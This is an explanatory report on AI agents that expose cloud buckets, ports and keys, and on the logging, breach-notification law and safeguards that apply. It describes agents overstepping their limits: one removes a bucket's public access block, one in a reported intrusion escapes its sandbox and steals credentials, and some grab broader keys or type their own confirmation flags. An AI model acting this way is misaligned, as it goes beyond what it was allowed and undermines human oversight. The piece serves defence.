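| Vultr | Yes | No |
| Crusoe | No | No |
| Lambda Labs | Apparently not | No |

If an agent opens a bucket on Cloudflare or Vultr, the provider has no log that would show the owner who read it. Lambda Labs keeps no settings record for its storage. InfoQ (2026) notes that Wiz left out several major services, including Backblaze B2 and Wasabi, and that one directory lists more than 90 S3-compatible providers. An owner has to check what their provider records before relying on it.

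### What "no evidence of access" is worth

Suppose, with invented figures, that an owner puts the chance that someone downloaded the files at 10% before checking any logs. If the access record catches 95% of downloads and shows none for the period, the chance falls to about 0.6%. If the owner has only the settings record, the chance stays at 10%, because that record would look the same whether or not anyone had downloaded the files. In both cases the owner could truthfully announce that there was no evidence of access. Readers of that statement need to know which logs the owner had, as they did with CISA's early assurance about its leak.

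Server access logging, AWS's cheaper alternative to CloudTrail's read entries, can leave gaps in the access record. Customers can use it for the cost of storage alone. AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* says that entries usually arrive within a few hours but occasionally never arrive. Requests made in the first hour after a customer switches it on may also be missing, so a short exposure could begin and end before the log is reliable. According to AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3*, CloudTrail delivers read entries every five minutes, includes anonymous visitors, and lets the owner check that nobody has altered the log files.

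A log entry shows that someone at a certain address requested a file, but not who they were or where the copy went next. Sometimes it doesn't identify the data either. tl;dr sec's *Anthropic and Meta Agents be Hackin', Agentic Incident Response Notebooks* describes research on S3 Vectors, an Amazon store for the numerical data that language models use to search documents. Even with read logging on, CloudTrail doesn't record which items someone read or changed, so investigators have to go through the whole index by hand.

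Logs also tend to record the developer's name when an agent used the developer's login. Google's storage service offers a partial fix. A program can attach up to four notes, such as a job number, to each request, and Google copies them into the audit log. A firm could have the agent's tools add a session number to every command automatically, since the agent might leave it out. An investigator could then match a public bucket to the session in which an agent opened it, even months later.

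### A bucket open for forty minutes

In another invented example, a furniture shop in Ireland keeps 3,000 customer files with names, addresses and invoices in an S3 bucket. An old settings file in the bucket contains the password to the shop's order database, which accepts logins from the internet. At 10:00 on a Tuesday, an AI agent can't get a product picture from the bucket to load on the website, so it removes the public access block and attaches a policy that lets anyone list and read the files. A developer notices at 10:40. The shop has a settings record but never switched on an access record.

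The developer closes the bucket by turning on all four parts of the public access block and deleting the public policy, which fully restores the setting. She then requests a file without logging in to check that S3 refuses.

At another provider, she would have to be careful with familiar commands. On one service Wiz tested, the AWS command for deleting a bucket's policy deleted the bucket itself. Wiz doesn't say whether that bucket had files in it, but an agent hurrying to correct its mistake could easily type the AWS command from habit.

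**Preserving the logs.** She saves CloudTrail's entries, the database's login records and the transcript of the agent's session, because they may be gone within days. She puts the copies in an account that neither the agent nor the shop's servers can change. CloudTrail delivers records of setting changes only every 15 minutes, so she exports them again later. If she is working alone, she saves the transcript and leaves the rest until she has dealt with the password, because an intruder might be reading the database.

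She also turns on access logging, although the bucket is now private. The log can't show what happened during the forty minutes, but CloudTrail also records refused requests. If a stranger requests a file called `invoice-20931-murphy.pdf` on Wednesday, that person has probably seen the list of files. The researchers who renamed their bait files every hour made the same inference. These steps don't repair anything, but the later ones depend on them.

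**Revoking the password.** Help Net Security advises finding out which programs depend on a secret before replacing it, to avoid an outage. For a password that has been public for forty minutes, she can spend a few minutes on this, but not a day. If she misses a program, the website may stop taking orders until somebody gives that program the new password, which costs money but is easy to fix.

Changing the password may not be enough, because in some common databases, such as PostgreSQL, a new password doesn't disconnect people who are already logged in. So she also ends all open sessions. By 10:55 the copied password no longer works, and the shop again controls who can log in, unless an intruder has created another way in. The shop can't undo an intruder's having read data before then.

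**An intruder may have added ways to get back in.** Help Net Security lists new keys, new accounts and new role assignments as the usual ones. The developer compares the database's accounts with those in Monday night's backup and checks whether anybody has changed orders or bank details.

A search limited to the leaked login can miss what the intruder did through other accounts. In an example from Azed and colleagues, an intruder who controls Bob's account gives storage rights to another account, Hacker2. Hacker2 then reads three files, which the log records under Hacker2's name. An investigator who checked only what Bob's account had read would wrongly conclude that the files were safe.

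Some kinds of access don't appear on any list. On Azure, anybody who has a storage account's key can use it to sign links that open files without a login, and the logs don't show that a link was created. The owner can cancel all the links signed with a key by replacing the key, even without knowing how many there are, but this also cuts off every legitimate program that uses the key or one of those links.

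If the developer finds a strange account, she can delete it and restore any changed orders from the backup. If she finds nothing, she still needs the database's login records to judge whether anyone got in. Complete records with no unfamiliar addresses are good evidence that nobody did. If the records are incomplete or missing, she could replace the whole database with Monday's copy. This would remove anything an intruder had added to it, but it would also remove the orders customers placed on Tuesday morning.

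No step restores the confidentiality of the customer files, and the developer can only estimate the chance that somebody took them. Based on the earlier estimate from company-named buckets, that chance is about one in 1,800 for forty minutes, or higher if a finder had already saved the bucket's name. The shop's usage reports might show an unusual jump in outgoing data. If outgoing data was normal, it's unlikely that anyone copied all 3,000 files, but someone could still have downloaded the small settings file.

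### Whom the shop has to tell

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the shop. Article 4(12) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to them. Accidents count, so it doesn't matter that an agent opened the bucket by mistake. If the shop could prove that nobody read the files, it might argue that it disclosed nothing. But Article 4(2) lists making data available as a form of disclosure, so a regulator might well treat the open bucket itself as a breach.

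Under Article 33, the shop must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The developer noticed on Tuesday morning, so the notice is due on Friday morning. The shop can send what it knows by then and add the rest later. If the breach is likely to put customers at high risk, Article 34 generally requires the shop to tell them as well. The shop must keep a record of the breach even if it notifies nobody.

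The missing access record is now a legal problem because, under Recital 85 in the regulation's introduction, the shop should be able to demonstrate that a risk is unlikely. The shop can cite the estimate of one in 1,800, but that figure comes from other people's decoys, and the authority needn't accept it. Notifying the authority therefore seems safer. With a complete access record that showed no strangers, the shop probably wouldn't have had to notify it.

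The EU may relax these duties. Under a package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, organisations would have to report only breaches likely to result in a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so, according to Mondaq's *Europe's Digital Omnibus*. Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states' governments had agreed their position on the package. That position includes the higher threshold and the longer deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* adds that each country would set up its own entry point for reports.

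This is a negotiating position, so the 72-hour rule still applies. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (24 November 2026) notes that negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has adopted its own position.

At present, the shop has to notify unless it can show that a risk is unlikely, so missing logs count against it. The proposal would raise the threshold so that the shop had to notify only if a high risk were likely. An owner who couldn't tell whether anybody had read the files could then more easily decide that the threshold hadn't been met. The change would avoid a lot of paperwork about harmless mistakes, but it would weaken one reason for keeping access records.

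The US rule for health data puts the burden on the organisation more explicitly. Suppose the clinic-software firm from the first section had opened a bucket of unencrypted files on American patients. Under section 164.402 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, an impermissible disclosure is presumed to be a breach unless the organisation shows a low probability that the data was compromised.

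The assessment has to cover at least four factors: how sensitive and identifiable the data are, who received them, whether anybody actually acquired or viewed them, and how far the organisation has reduced the risk. An access record helps establish who received the data and whether they viewed them. Without one, the firm would struggle to rebut the presumption. It would have to inform the clinics, which would have to tell the patients without unreasonable delay, at most 60 days after discovering the breach.

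### Blocks and narrow permissions

The furniture shop could have stopped the accident before 10:00 by blocking public buckets across its whole AWS account. The block on the bucket itself didn't help, because the agent had the right to remove it. An account-wide block only works if an administrator sets it from a login that the agent can't use.

Wiz calls public buckets one of the biggest sources of security incidents on AWS and describes the default block on new buckets as one of Amazon's responses. It gives no before-and-after count, so the size of the effect is unknown. The mechanism seems reliable, since S3 refuses the visitor's request. The block would make some extra work for the shop, which would have to keep its product pictures in a separate account where public files are allowed.

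A block on public access doesn't cover presigned URLs, which are links that contain their own proof of permission. On AWS, anyone who gets hold of one may be able to use it for up to seven days. According to tl;dr sec, none of the six smaller providers has an equivalent block. Cloudflare does slow discovery by putting a random prefix in a public bucket's address and preventing strangers from listing its files.

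An agent that repairs web pages may need to read pictures and upload new ones, but it doesn't need to decide who else can read them. The right to change access policies is the most important one to withhold. In the research on S3 Vectors, just one policy change from a compromised login let an outside account read, write and delete the data.

How much a key's access can be limited depends on the provider. AWS lets owners restrict a key to reading files or to certain internet addresses, and Cloudflare and DigitalOcean offer read-only keys for a single bucket. Vultr, Crusoe and Lambda Labs offer no such limits. Someone has to work out which rights each task needs, and an agent with too few rights will stop halfway.

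Giving an agent a key with narrow permissions protects little if the agent can also reach a key with broader ones. In the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026, an AI agent escaped from its isolated environment, gained full control of a machine and stole 136 credentials. That agent was attacking, but an agent with an ordinary task might also try a broader key it finds in a settings file when its own doesn't work.

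### Approval before anything opens

Some openings are legitimate, so somebody has to decide which ones to allow. A firm can require a person's approval before an agent gives outsiders access.

One objection is that people approve such requests by habit. Cybernews partly blames habit for the leaked Claude Code approvals, suggesting that developers may stop checking commands carefully after too many interruptions, but it offers no measurements. The leaked files are indirect evidence of this, because developers permanently approved commands that contained a password. Some of them may have read the password and not minded.

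The objection is convincing for prompts that appear all day. Suppose a developer answers 100 prompts a day and one in 5,000 opens something to outsiders. She then sees a dangerous prompt once every ten weeks, and hardly anyone stays alert for that long. If the firm asks her only about openings, she sees one request in ten weeks and has time to read it carefully. Boris Cherny of Anthropic now recommends Claude Code's "auto mode" over lists of permissions kept by hand. Fewer routine prompts could make the remaining ones more noticeable, if the program still prompts the developer before it opens anything.

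The wording of the request probably matters as well. A developer can easily approve a line of code followed by "Allow?" without considering what it does. She is less likely to do so if she is told that anyone on the internet will be able to read 3,001 files, one of which contains a password. The person who approves should preferably not be the one waiting for the result, and the approval should cover only one opening and set a time for it to end.

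The check has to be outside the agent's control. GitHub's long confirmation flag doesn't stop an agent that can type it. It is safer if the agent has no permission to open security settings and the approver makes the change from their own login.

Approval slows work, especially at night, when an agent may sit idle until morning. Approval also fails when nobody recognises the request as an opening. The agents that published screenshots for reviewers might have asked for permission to upload some pictures, and a busy developer would probably have agreed. These arguments are plausible, but testing them fairly would require comparing how many risky openings people approve under each kind of request.

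### Scanning before publication

A scanner can check each commit on the developer's machine, or as it arrives at GitHub, and reject any that contains a secret. This blocks the secrets it detects before outsiders can copy them.

In Apiiro's test on files of approved commands, each of two popular scanners missed more than 40% of the files, and 19% got past both. That was a hard test, and scanners should do better with keys in a standard format, but even some machine-made keys don't have one. Wiz found that access keys from Vultr and Lambda Labs are 20 letters and digits with no fixed prefix, and that GitHub's scanning doesn't recognise the storage keys of any of the six providers.

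Running two scanners takes little effort and is clearly worthwhile on these figures. The scanners will have less to find if developers also follow Apiiro's advice to keep passwords out of commands and refer instead to a secrets manager, a program that stores them separately.

An owner needs to scan a repository's whole history before making it public. The clinic's password entered a private repository in the spring, so a scan of new commits on the day of the exposure would have missed it. The main drawback is false alarms, which people have to sort through. A developer can also often switch the check off, as the CISA contractor did.

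### Ports that close themselves

A port rule with an end time limits the damage if everybody forgets about it. Microsoft's just-in-time access for Azure machines works this way. It only shortens the exposure, and its benefit depends on what the owner fears.

In the earlier model with ten machines sweeping the internet, a port that closes after ten minutes still has an 88% chance of being found. Attacks take longer: the median time to the first attack on the AI software in AWS's decoys was 107 minutes. In the same simple model, that gives about a 6% chance of an attack within ten minutes and near certainty if the port is left open over a weekend. Expiry therefore does little to keep a port from being found, but it can prevent most attacks. The estimate doesn't hold for an attacker who is already watching that machine.

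Expiry can interrupt a long task, and on AWS an existing connection may stay open after the rule is removed. If the agent knows which address needs to connect, allowing only that address is even better, because scans from other addresses get no response.

### Keys that expire

Short-lived keys expire soon after a leak even if nobody notices it. If a one-hour key leaks at a random moment in its life, it has an 87% chance of still working eight minutes later, which is about when most first visits came in Codatus' experiment. For a 15-minute key, the chance is 47%. Neither key would still work after 47 hours, which is how long Cybenari's planted key went unused on a web server. Short-lived keys therefore help only moderately against the fastest harvesters on GitHub, but they stop nearly everyone who needs hours to find a leak. They would also prevent leaked keys from staying valid for years,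 as GitGuardian and Truffle Security found.

In the Hugging Face intrusion, one of the stolen credentials was a reusable key for Tailscale, a service that connects a company's machines in a private network. The agent used it to add 181 devices to the network over four days. According to tl;dr sec, Avery Pennarun of Tailscale attributes this to a long-lived key within the agent's reach and recommends short-lived tokens issued by the cloud provider. Tailscale has an interest in blaming the key rather than its own product, but a reusable key is enough to explain what happened.

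Switching to short-lived tokens takes work because every program must be changed to request new ones. The programs also all depend on the service that issues the tokens. Expiry doesn't remove what an intruder has already built. A one-hour token might have stopped the agent from adding devices after the first hour, but someone would still have had to find and remove those it had already added.
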